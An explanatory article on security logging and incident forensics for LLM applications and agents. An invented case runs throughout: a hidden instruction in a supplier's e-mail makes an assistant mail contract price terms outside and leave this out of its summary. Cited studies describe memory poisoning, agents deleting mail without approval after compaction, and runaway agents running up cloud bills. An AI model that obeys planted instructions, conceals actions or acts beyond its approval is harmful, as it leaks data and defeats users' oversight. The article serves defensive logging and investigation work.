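# Security Logging for LLM Applications: What Incident Responders Need That Performance Logs Omit

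## What performance logs record and what incident responders must establish

Security logging for applications built on large language models (LLMs) means keeping records that let an investigator establish who did what, to which data, and with what effect. An LLM is a program that, by itself, can only take in text and produce text in reply. An LLM application combines the model with software that looks up documents, reads mail, queries databases or runs commands on its behalf. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a special case of LLM application in which the model works towards a goal over several steps with limited human intervention.

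Operators of LLM applications usually have logs already, but most of these are performance logs, kept to run the service. They record latency (how long the answer took), token counts, cost, error rates and status codes. Tokens are the small chunks into which a model's provider breaks text, and providers typically bill by the number of them. A security log is for incident responders, and should let someone who was not there work out, perhaps weeks later, who acted, on which data and with what result. The two kinds of log overlap in places, and a jump in a performance figure is sometimes the first sign of an attack, but in some incidents the performance log looks normal.

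### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a manufacturing company gives its staff an assistant that can read their e-mail, search 12,000 company documents and send e-mail. An employee in purchasing asks it to summarise a supplier's latest e-mail and check it against the supplier's contract. The e-mail looks ordinary, but the sender has added an instruction below the signature in white text on a white background. It tells the assistant to send the contract's price terms to an outside address and to leave this out of the summary.

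Zhang and colleagues divide a typical request into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, with possible loops in the middle. The purchasing request goes through them as follows.

First, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text and other input that the model receives for one call. The harness is the code around the model, and it also runs tool calls and stores memory. Here the context contains the developers' standing instructions, the employee's message, earlier messages from the conversation and a list of available functions. It may also contain memory, which is text that the application saved in an earlier session. When the context grows long, the harness may replace its older parts with a shorter summary. This is called compaction, and afterward the model receives only the summary of those parts.

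The harness then sends the context to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox, so it replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function. Here, the function reads the supplier's latest e-mail. The harness runs it, adds the e-mail, including its white text, to the context, and calls the model again. The model replies with another tool call, this time to search for the contract. The harness then performs retrieval, which means it fetches documents from the store and adds passages from them to the context.

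By the third model call, the context holds the employee's question, the e-mail and the price terms as one stretch of text. The model follows the instruction in the e-mail and requests to send a message containing the price terms to an outside address. The harness confirms that the assistant is allowed to send mail, then sends the message. On the fourth call, the model accurately summarizes the visible e-mail, and the employee reads the summary and moves on.

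The supplier's trick is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Microsoft (2026), in a March post on detecting prompt abuse, calls the attack indirect when the instruction sits in a document, web page, e-mail or chat. In the post's milder example, a finance analyst clicks a link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. The link ends in a fragment, the part of a web address after the "#" sign, which browsers never send to the server. The tool copies the whole address into its prompt, including an instruction in the fragment to make the summary highly negative. The analyst has done nothing unsafe, and the tool has worked as designed. The damage is a slanted summary that looks trustworthy, though no data leaves the company.

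Both attacks depend on a trust boundary, where data passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The supplier's e-mail crossed one when it entered the context beside the developers' instructions, and the price terms crossed another on the way out.

### Two performance records

The fictional company's performance log has one line per request, which gives the combined figures for all model calls. The right-hand column below shows another request from the same morning, in which a colleague asked the assistant to check a different supplier's e-mail against the contract and e-mail the relevant clause to the accounts department.

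| Field | Request with the hidden instruction | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Input tokens | 6,240 | 6,105 |
| Output tokens | 410 | 395 |
| Status code | 200 | 200 |

The two requests differ by 135 input tokens, about two per cent, which one extra paragraph in an e-mail would explain. The difference of 15 output tokens amounts to a short sentence, and a busy network could add the extra two tenths of a second. Both requests returned status 200, the web's standard code for success, and both did succeed, since the searches ran, the model answered and the mail went out. The table would be just as believable with its column headings swapped.

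More detailed performance records would not help much. Many operators collect traces, which link the records of one request across components as a series of timed steps called spans. For the purchasing request, the trace would list four model calls, one mailbox read, one document search and one sent message. The colleague's harmless request has the same spans in the same order. The two requests differ in the recipient's address and the text of the e-mail, and a trace made up of names and timings contains neither. To have the text, the company would need content capture, which means storing the text of prompts, outputs and tool results. Many systems keep little of this text. Microsoft observes in a 2026 post on incident response for AI that minimal logging, restricted retention and anonymised inputs are common privacy defaults, and that they narrow the record available to investigators.

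Another Microsoft post, from March 2026, on observability (the ability to tell from outside what a running system is doing), describes a scenario in which an e-mail agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes its content back as trusted input, and the e-mail agent forwards sensitive documents to unauthorised recipients. The usual health metrics again "stay green" throughout.

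### Conventional security logs and where they stop

Performance logs were not designed to detect intruders, and most companies keep conventional security logs for that. The standard guidance for developers is the *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* lists performance monitoring among the other uses of application logs, and advises that logs collected for purposes other than security often belong in a separate place. The events it recommends recording wherever possible include successful and failed logins, refused access, input that fails validation, and the use of higher-risk functions such as data export or a change of privileges. Each entry should give "when, where, who and what", plus an identifier that links all the events of one user interaction.

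A companion page, OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet*, proposes fixed names for such events so that monitoring software can search for them across all of a company's applications. For example, a successful login is logged as `authn_login_success`, a refused request as `authz_fail`, and reading a file marked as sensitive as `sensitive_read`.

In the invented case, these records would show that the purchasing employee had logged in. If someone had marked the contract as sensitive, a `sensitive_read` entry would show when the assistant opened it. The company's mail server separately logs the sender, recipient, time and size of the outgoing message. A responder who already suspects a leak and knows roughly where to look could therefore find the message.

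Nothing in the same records would raise the suspicion, though. They contain no `authz_fail`, because the assistant had permission to read the contract and send mail, and no validation failure, because the e-mail was well formed. OWASP's *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021) begins its advice with failed logins, failed access checks and failed input validation. This makes sense for attackers who have to force their way past a control, but every step the supplier's instruction caused was permitted and succeeded.

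The records also don't show the cause. They show a login, a file read and an outgoing message within a few seconds of each other, which has at least three possible explanations: the employee leaked the contract on purpose, the assistant made a mistake, or someone outside planted an instruction. The company would treat these very differently. OWASP's "who" is hard to fill in because the employee typed the request, the supplier wrote the instruction and the message went out from the assistant's account.

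An LLM security log has to close that gap. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that publishes guidance for smaller organisations, would have companies record the following, alongside identity and ordinary security telemetry:

- the prompt, or a redacted version of it, and the version of the model and its standing instructions
- the documents that the application retrieved, and whether it allowed or blocked each access
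- every tool call, with its parameters, its target and any human approval
- the output and where it went
- changes to plugins, permissions and models

Microsoft adds the provenance of each component of the context, meaning a record of where the content came from and how it arrived, along with a label for how far the system trusted it. It adds these details to resolve the ambiguity just described, since they let a security team tell a model error from an exploited trust boundary.

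Much of OWASP's older advice also applies to the new records. This includes the linking identifier, although it may need to cover more than one request. Microsoft points to attacks that unfold over many turns, each harmless when read alone, and recommends an identifier that lasts as long as the application's memory. OWASP's call for tamper detection also applies, since an intruder who can edit a log can remove his own traces. One way to detect tampering is a hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes are visible.

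### Why the request and the code version do not explain the outcome

If an ordinary program without a model had mailed the price terms to an outside address, its developers would rerun the request in a test environment on the same version of the code. They would find the line that sent the mail and the faulty condition that led to it, correct the condition, and repeat the request to check that the message no longer goes out. Some faults in ordinary software are harder to trace because they depend on timing or stored data. Even then, the data fill fields that a programmer designed, and the code determines what the program can do with them.

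Microsoft's 2026 incident-response post starts from this practice of replaying the failure. Responders trace a known code path, find the defect and patch it. Because the same input gives the same bad output, they can rerun it to test the patch. Microsoft writes that "AI breaks it". The same prompt may give a different output tomorrow, and the root cause lies in a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and users' inputs. The post also warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

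That argument relies mostly on randomness, which is the lesser obstacle to reproducing the output in the invented case. Suppose the model always gave the same reply to the same context. The company's developers have the employee's request and the exact version of the harness, but when they rerun the request on a test mailbox, nothing leaks. The test mailbox lacks the supplier's e-mail, which contained the instruction and is part of neither the request nor the code.

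What an LLM application does depends on the content it receives, and would even if its output involved no chance. Microsoft's observability post explains that traditional services take bounded inputs with a defined format, whereas the input to an AI system is "assembled context", including whatever the system has retrieved. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, a guidance page for enterprises, adds that operational telemetry can explain conventional software because the paths through it are predictable, but that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of whether an AI system is behaving reliably. Microsoft sells the monitoring products these pages recommend, so its remedies call for some caution, but anyone can check its diagnosis against a case like the supplier's e-mail. Zhang and colleagues, who work at two Singapore universities, independently reach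 the same diagnosis. They write that faults in conventional software tend to have explicit symptoms, while attacks on LLMs often cause failures that are implicit and depend on context.

### Attacks that do show in cost and load

Some attacks consist of heavy use, and a token count is good evidence of them. The most common involves API keys, the secret strings that identify a program to a paid service. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the term LLMjacking for illegally using someone else's model at the victim's expense, most often with stolen credentials. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques on Amazon's cloud, notes that the thief can then resell the access.

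Attackers who steal cloud credentials can run up charges large enough to stand out. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon 10 to 15 dollars a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, leaving the agency with a 14,000-dollar charge for a single day. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, has handled thefts that led to charges of nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained them. It advises customers to set spending limits that raise an alert when usage departs sharply from its baseline.

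A runaway agent leaves the same kind of trace as a thief. In a second case from InfoQ, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon account and told it to scan a small hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers, then applied its own set-up template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The bill was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

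In both cases the first warning came from the credit card. Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and budget alerts use the same delayed data. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services, records a model call or a new server within minutes, so a team that sets alerts on those events can learn of the problem up to a day sooner. The team also needs the provider's usage figures for the whole account, because a thief with a copied key calls the provider directly, bypassing the victim's harness, and the application's own token counts don't include those calls. According to Unit 42, an attacker who holds a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts and logging.

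A jump in token use is a reason to investigate, but responders can't tell from the count alone whether it came from theft, a looping agent, a change of model or higher sales. Baselines for other quantities let alerts catch somewhat more. Microsoft suggests monitoring the frequency of tool calls and the volume of retrieval as well as token use. Such an alert would very probably have fired if the supplier's instruction had asked for all 12,000 documents, but the instruction asked for only one passage from one contract.

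### The responder's questions

Once someone raises an alarm, responders must reconstruct what happened. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a playbook in which investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and which services were involved. They then determine what the system accessed and what data it may have exposed, and only then assess alerts, such as a suspected prompt injection, in light of those findings. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives a similar list for scoping an incident, and adds whether data was sent externally and whether anyone changed the configuration.

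Incident responders must base their answers on records with exact links to one another. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, uses the example of an automated bank transfer. The tool log can establish which account number the agent submitted. The agent's accompanying explanation may cite "in-3" as the source of that number, but an investigator can establish which input that is only if there is a binding, which is a recorded link between an identifier used in one record and the exact record it refers to. Without a binding, an investigator who correctly guesses which record "in-3" refers to still has no evidence for the link.

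For the purchasing request, a responder would need to answer seven questions.

1. Who started it? The employee typed the request and the supplier's e-mail supplied the instruction, and the records have to keep the two apart. Someone may also have hijacked the supplier's mailbox.
2. What did the model read? The answer covers the e-mail as the harness passed it on, white letters included, the contract passages, the standing instructions in force that day, and any memory.
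3. What did it do? It read one e-mail, ran one search and sent one message. For each of these the responder needs the arguments as well as the name of the tool.
4. With what authority did it act? The harness let the message go because the assistant may send mail. The responder has to find out whose permission that was, whether it extended to outside addresses, and whether any person approved the message.
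5. What data left? "Contract text" is too vague for the company's lawyers, who will want the passage itself and the address that received it.
6. Who else is affected? The supplier may have sent the same e-mail to other employees, and each of them may have asked for a summary.
7. Is it still happening? The e-mail is still in the mailbox, and the next request that reads it could set off the same three tool calls. If the assistant saved any of its text to memory, deleting the e-mail will not be enough.

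## Recording the context that shaped a model's output

Responders often find that nobody kept a record of what the model read. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for one in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can send mail, control a browser and run commands. They performed one action at a time, copied the disk after each, and compared successive copies to find changed files. OpenClaw had saved full transcripts of its conversations and tool calls, but not the context it had sent to the model. Investigators have to approximate that context from settings, memory files and logs, any of which may have changed since the incident.

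To avoid the guesswork, the harness can write a context record for every model call. One record per request is not enough because the context can change between calls. The supplier's e-mail, for example, entered the context only at the second call. Each record lists every piece of the context on its own line, with its identifier, version, source, position and the time the harness added it.

### The parts of the context

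The context usually begins with the system instructions, the developers' standing orders to the model. Without a record of their exact text, the company can't establish whether a rule against sending contract terms outside was in force on the day of the leak or was added afterwards. A single version number may not be enough, since some harnesses build the instructions from several files. OpenClaw, for example, uses a handful of text files that both the agent and its owner can edit. Its transcripts show the edits the agent made with its own tools, but not those the owner made directly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the harness store a fingerprint of each instruction file every time it loads the file.

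The record also needs the tool descriptions. For each function the model may call, the harness supplies a name, a plain-language explanation and a list of parameters. Without the version and full text of these, responders can't tell whether the model was able to send mail in that session, or whether the wording of a description influenced what it did. OpenClaw's session file may contain the tools' names and the length of their descriptions, but never the descriptions. Its logs list the tools available in each run, but the entries don't name the session, so an investigator has to match them by time. OpenClaw also deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts.

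For each message in the conversation history, the harness should record the identifier, the author, the position in the sequence, and whether the model received the original text or a summary. The employee may have made a request ten minutes earlier that explains the assistant's action, and a record of only the latest message would make the assistant appear to have acted unprompted.

For each memory entry loaded into the model's context, the log should record an identifier, the text as loaded, and the date and session in which the application saved it. Without the date, a responder may search e-mails from the day of the incident for an instruction that arrived a month earlier.

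For each retrieved passage, the record should contain the document's identifier and version, the passage's clause or character range, and the search query that found it. A link alone isn't enough because it opens the current version of the document.

The user's message comes last in this order. The harness should log the account, the channel and the text as typed, separately from anything it added around that text. Otherwise responders can't distinguish what the person asked for from what other people or programs put in. The role label "user" doesn't show that a person typed the text, because when OpenClaw's main agent delegates a task to a helper agent, the task appears in the helper's transcript under that same role.

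The log needs a separate field for each item's position in the context because the order varies. A harness that searches before the first model call puts the retrieved passages ahead of the user's message. In the purchasing request, the model's output triggered the retrieval of the e-mail and the contract, so both came after the user's message.

### Model, settings and filters

The log should record both the model name the harness requests and the name the provider normally includes in its reply. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) kept both for 200 calls to each model it tested. It requested one of them as `mistral-large-latest`, and the replies contained the same alias with no version number, so the record doesn't show which version answered. Even a specific name may not identify the version, because *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may silently put a new or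 retrained version behind an unchanged name. Recording the exact time of the call at least lets an investigator ask the provider what was running then.

The most important sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* sent no settings and recorded the providers' undisclosed defaults as "unknown". This is better than a blank, which a later reader might take for zero. A logged temperature may also have had no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes the documentation of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which accepts a temperature without an error but ignores it. The study sent the model the same prompt twice at temperature 0 and got the same answer with two differently worded derivations. The field should therefore be called "temperature requested".

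Content filters are separate programs that check text entering or leaving the model, for example for abuse or injected instructions. Microsoft advises operators to capture the filters' policy decisions along with their other telemetry. An entry that contains only "passed" doesn't show which text the filter checked, so the record should include the filter's name and version, the text it checked, the verdict, and what the harness did in response. The company needs a better filter if the white text reached the purchasing assistant because the filter misjudged it, but a better one wouldn't help if the filter only ever received the employee's message.

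### The context record for the purchasing request

The harness might have written this log entry for the third of the four model calls, which produced the request to send the price terms. It begins with the details of the call.

```
call          request 5521, call 3 of 4, 09:41:09.0
model         requested: large-latest    returned: large-2026-08-11
temperature   requested: 0               applied: unknown
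filter        prompt-scan v5
              position 5 checked, no finding
              positions 7 and 9 not checked
```

The contents of the context follow in order.

| Position | Part | Identifier and version | Source | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System instructions | purchasing-assistant, v14 | Company's developers | 09:41:07.2 |
| 2 | Tool descriptions | mail-and-search, v7 | Company's developers | 09:41:07.2 |
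| 3 | History | Session 881, messages 1–4, original text | Employee and assistant | 09:41:07.2 |
| 4 | Memory | None loaded | – | 09:41:07.2 |
| 5 | User message | Session 881, message 5 | Purchasing employee, company chat | 09:41:07.2 |
| 6 | Tool call A | `read_mail` | Model | 09:41:07.8 |
| 7 | Tool result | E-mail 30177 | Supplier's address, through call A | 09:41:08.0 |
| 8 | Tool call B | `search_documents` | Model | 09:41:08.6 |
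| 9 | Retrieved passage | Contract C-0417, v3, clause 8 | Document store, through call B | 09:41:08.9 |

The mail server's log contains the outside address that received the message, so the responder searches the text of all nine positions for that address. It occurs only at position 7, within the hidden instruction. The source column shows that this text came from the supplier's address, and call A identifies the particular e-mail. In the message at position 5, the employee asks for a summary and a comparison and mentions no recipient. For the colleague's harmless request, position 5 would contain the instruction to write to the accounts department.

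The search works only if the responder has the text as the harness passed it to the model, either in the log or in a stored original that matches a fingerprint in the log. An ordinary mail program shows only blank space below the e-mail's signature. If an attacker split or encoded the address, the responder would have to read the passages instead of searching them.

The row for memory records that the context contained none, which rules out memory as an explanation for the output. If the harness left the row out, the responder wouldn't know whether the context contained no memory or the harness didn't log memory.

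### Why a rerun is no substitute

Without a context record, resending the request would give responders only weak evidence, even with the supplier's e-mail still in the live mailbox.

A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

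p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If there are only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88 per cent chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that in an agent, one different token can lead to a different search query or tool call, which changes the starting point for every later step.

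In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, to measure how much their behaviour varied between runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences across the 1,140 runs came from the models. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement between runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. Fewer than 5 per cent of final answers matched word for word.

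The lower score for arguments matters to an investigator because the supplier's attack depends on one argument, the recipient's address. But many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice", and agents with less consistent arguments were not measurably less likely to complete their tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at temperature 1, a common default, so the figures describe ordinary use rather than the best results that careful settings could achieve.

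Even with greedy decoding, rounding can make the same prompt produce different outputs, although many test procedures assume it won't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With four significant digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can give different tokens alone and in a batch, because fast software picks the order of additions to suit the shape of the calculation. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one is chosen.

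The effect can be large. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran small open models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on identical hardware with greedy decoding, changing only the 16-bit number format. The output changed for between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts. Because this test compared two formats, it says little about how often a single service would give different outputs for the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test of repeated runs by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large open model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. With software that computes the same way regardless of how requests are batched, all 1,000 were identical. A company that runs its own model can therefore get rid of this variation, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

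A model's output can vary in wording between runs without varying in behavior. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced 6 to 11 versions of the same code per experiment. All of them were correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments. Still, a clean rerun of the purchasing request wouldn't rule out the supplier's e-mail as the cause, because the model might follow the hidden instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

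A rerun becomes even less useful as the weeks pass. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls rerunning a prompt next month "a new experiment" because hosted models drift. The material the model read changes too. The employee may have deleted the e-mail, the legal department may have replaced the contract, and an attacker who plants text on his own web page can remove it after the attack succeeds. Programmers can make random draws repeatable with a fixed starting number, called a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page from changing.

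A rerun may not leave the same traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. They fixed every variable they could and still didn't get identical runs. So an investigator who repeats an action to learn which file to examine may examine the wrong one.

Replaying the record works better than repeating the request. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves each response from the model and the tools as it reaches the harness, then replays the saved responses in place of live ones. Developers can then change one component and run only that component live. In the purchasing case, they could add a rule against outside addresses, replay the model's original request to send the mail, and check that the rule stops it. Full replays were identical in 20 repetitions, and Chronicle's tests distinguished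 faulty code from corrected code in all six recorded failures, though the model's responses in those were simulated. This kind of replay tests the harness but can't show what the model would have done with a different context, because the model never runs.

### Memory and the delay between cause and effect

Suppose the supplier's white text had contained a less conspicuous instruction, to remember to copy all price correspondence to the outside address. The assistant saves the instruction to memory, and no data leaves the company that morning. Three weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to write to another buyer about prices. The harness loads the saved entry into the context, and the assistant copies the price terms to the outside address. The context record for that day lists the memory entry but no e-mail from the supplier.

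To trace a memory entry to its source, a responder needs a record made when the application saved the entry. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness log which pieces of context the entry came from, who or what wrote it, and the result of any check. They would also keep the source conversation for as long as the memory exists, because a link to a deleted conversation is useless. In their example, an auditor starts from a prohibited action, finds the memory entry in that session's context, and follows the entry's source identifiers to a web page that the agent had read in an earlier session.

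Many applications also consolidate their memory by extracting facts from past conversations and merging them into short entries. In the process they can lose track of who stated each fact. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of conversations that contained the same claim. The user made the claim directly in one conversation, while in the other it came from a source that couldn't settle the matter, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. "The user lives in Seattle" may justify a change to the user's profile if the user said it, but not if it came from a stranger's e-mail. Both conversations can produce the same memory entry, and then nobody can tell from the entry where the claim came from.

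Zhan and colleagues combined seven consolidation methods, adapted from common memory systems, with seven models, and ran 350 pairs through each combination. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim came out with more authority than its source had given it. The remaining combination saved no unauthorised claims, so it had none to upgrade. Averaged over all combinations, the methods upgraded 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims. But they kept only 26 per cent of those claims, so they upgraded roughly two thirds of the ones they kept.

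When the researchers gave models a memory entry without its source, the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3 per cent of cases on average. In a separate test of the whole process, storing a label for the source's authority with each entry eliminated these actions. The essential field for investigators is the one that links each entry to its original message, and the harness has to preserve that link through every merge.

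### What compaction removes

Compaction can cause a similar loss within one session. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, and it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the approval requirement.

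In those 28 sessions, compaction removed a condition the user had set, so an investigator would need both the full transcript and the compacted context to see what happened. An investigator with only the transcript would wrongly conclude that the model had disobeyed the condition. One with only the compacted context might wrongly blame the user for never setting it.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted conditions of this kind into conversations of 100,000 tokens or more and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, the compactors kept 17 per cent. Two methods that don't use an LLM to write a summary kept none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the conversations and the prompt. Retention also depended on length, reaching about 90 per cent in one set of conversations when the context was only 10,000 tokens long. It was also low for conditions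 that had not been artificially inserted. The team tested 126 conditions that people had written into real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that context summaries tend to keep what an agent needs to finish its task but lose rules about how it should work and what it must not do. Responders need those rules to judge whether an action was permitted.

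The harness should therefore save every summary under its own identifier, with the range of messages it replaced, the model and prompt that produced it, and a pointer to the full transcript. Shah and Kathrotia add to this record a list of the user's conditions that each round of compaction kept or dropped. Compaction could drop a user's condition but keep an attacker's instruction. For example, a summary written after the assistant had read the supplier's e-mail might list "send price terms to the outside address" among the remaining tasks. Without the link to the original messages, that instruction would look like the employee's own request.

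### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Gruber and Hilgert found this reasoning in OpenClaw's transcripts and consider it the closest approximation investigators have to an agent's intent. It may show how the model interpreted the request, which alternatives it considered and why it chose a tool. In the purchasing case, a line such as "the e-mail asks for the price terms to go to this address" would lead the responder to position 7.

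The logged reasoning would still not prove the cause. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations, including some by model providers, in which the visible reasoning frequently omitted cues that had shaped the model's answer, and they caution against treating that text as a fully faithful record. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write audit records because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. Even if the purchasing assistant's reasoning never mentioned the e-mail, the supplier could still be responsible.

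A plausible justification can mislead too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. The assistant might have cited clause 8 of the contract as its reason for writing to the outside address, although the clause contained only the prices and no reason to send them anywhere.

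Providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini also hold back much of the reasoning. They return a summary and an encrypted version that the customer can't read, and OpenClaw stores whatever it receives. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but the provider decides what goes into them. The record should state whether the harness received full reasoning, a summary or an encrypted block. It should also state what the user saw, because OpenClaw hides some models' reasoning from the user. Otherwise, an investigator reading the transcript could assume that the employee had known about the hidden instruction.

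The company could test the cause more directly by running the recorded context with and without the suspect text. With the mail function disconnected, it could send the context of the third call to the same model 50 times unchanged and 50 times without the white text, then count how often the output in each set includes a request to send the price terms. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses similar interventions to attribute failures, and it reports how often a replay reproduces the original action instead of assuming that it will. Such tools are at an early stage, and NovaFabric still labels its version experimental. The test also depends on the provider still offering the model version used in the incident.

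## Recording tool calls and the authority behind them

A responder can use the context record to work out why the model asked to send the price terms. The request then had to pass a permission check in the harness and reach the company's mail server through an account that could send mail. To find out whose permission allowed this, the responder needs a second record that traces the tool call from the model's request to its effect.

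### The stages of one tool call

Before each model call, the harness offers the model a set of tools. In the purchasing request, these were `read_mail`, `search_documents` and `send_mail`. The employee had asked only for a summary and a comparison, so the list shows that the assistant had access to a mail-sending tool it didn't need.

The model then picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness may add defaults or correct formats before executing the call, so it should save both the proposed call exactly as the model wrote it and the arguments used in execution. If the recipient differs between the two versions, the harness changed it.

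Next, the harness checks the proposal against its policy. The record needs the rule, its version, the decision, and the arguments the rule tested. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building harnesses. All three control which tools the model gets, but none checks argument values by default. The purchasing harness has the same gap, since it lets the assistant send mail to any address. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the important question about an agent usually concerns these values, such as whether it may write to a particular recipient.

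Some rules require a person to decide. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on agents, includes a sample policy that requires the user to approve any file write above 10 MB. The harness refuses the write if the user doesn't answer within 30 seconds. The record of an approval needs the person's identity, the time, the exact arguments the person saw, and a count of how often the harness has used the approval. The count matters because Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retry a step or resume after a crash and act on one approval several times. If the log records only a "yes", responders can't tell from it that a second payment reused the approval for the first.

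Execution, result and effect need separate entries because they don't always match. For example, if the connection drops just after the mail server accepts the message, the harness has executed the call, but the result is a timeout. The model then tells the employee that sending failed, even though the price terms are in the outside mailbox.

### The record for the outgoing mail

The model's request to send the price terms was the third tool call, after the mailbox read (A) and the document search (B). The full record might look like this.

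```
call        C, request 5521, session 881, from model call 3 of 4
offered     read_mail, search_documents, send_mail
            mail-and-search v7, fingerprint 9c41e7
proposed    09:41:09.5   send_mail
            to           terms@outside.example
            subject      Contract C-0417
            body         stored text 88130, fingerprint 5e07b2
policy      09:41:09.5   mail-rules v3, rule 2: assistant may send mail
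            decision     allow (rule does not test recipient)
approval    none (rule 2 requires none)
authority   user         employee 2291
            agent        purchasing-assistant, instance 7
            account      svc-assistant, permission mail.send
execution   09:41:09.6   attempt 1, arguments as proposed
result      09:41:09.8   mail server accepted message
            message ID   5521-C-1@assistant.example
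effect      09:41:09.8   mail server log, entry 4F7A2
            sender       svc-assistant
            recipients   1: terms@outside.example
```

The responder can now see that the assistant used the `svc-assistant` account's permission, that rule 2 allowed any recipient, and that nobody approved the message. The company therefore needs to rewrite rule 2, whatever it does about the supplier.

Such records are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's test software, the record of an action averaged 711 bytes and took a median of 22 microseconds to write, without any check that needs a model.

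If rule 2 had forbidden outside addresses, the harness would have refused call C and the e-mail would not have gone out. A log of completed calls would then show one mailbox read and one search, the same as for a summary with no attack. The refused call would be the only sign in the tool log that the attack had reached the model. It would also contain the attacker's address, which the company could use to search other mailboxes for copies of the attacker's e-mail. After a refusal, the model may try another way to send the terms out, such as putting them in a shared document, and a responder needs the refused call to understand the later one.

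Failed tool calls can be as informative as successful ones. If a model requests a tool that the harness doesn't have, it may be following an instruction that an attacker wrote for another company's assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes an outcome field in its audit record for calls between agents, with the values completed, failed and rejected.

Chen and colleagues show why the links between log entries matter. In their scenario, a coding agent reads a hidden instruction in a bug report, opens a file of cloud passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. The log records the file read and the outgoing request but doesn't connect them. Both calls look normal, so nobody notices the leak for days.

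Their annotated audit entry links each tool call to the session, the step of the agent's plan, and the capability token, a credential that grants a limited permission for a limited time. The entry also records how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it. An investigator could then find which calls in a session used a certain token after the plan changed. The purchasing assistant makes no explicit plan, so its plan fields would be empty.

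Chen and colleagues recommend storing fingerprints of arguments instead of the text where privacy matters. A responder can check a suspected address against a fingerprint but can't recover an unknown address from it, so logs of outgoing mail should keep the recipient's address readable. Chen and colleagues call their log entry illustrative, and nobody has tested it in production.

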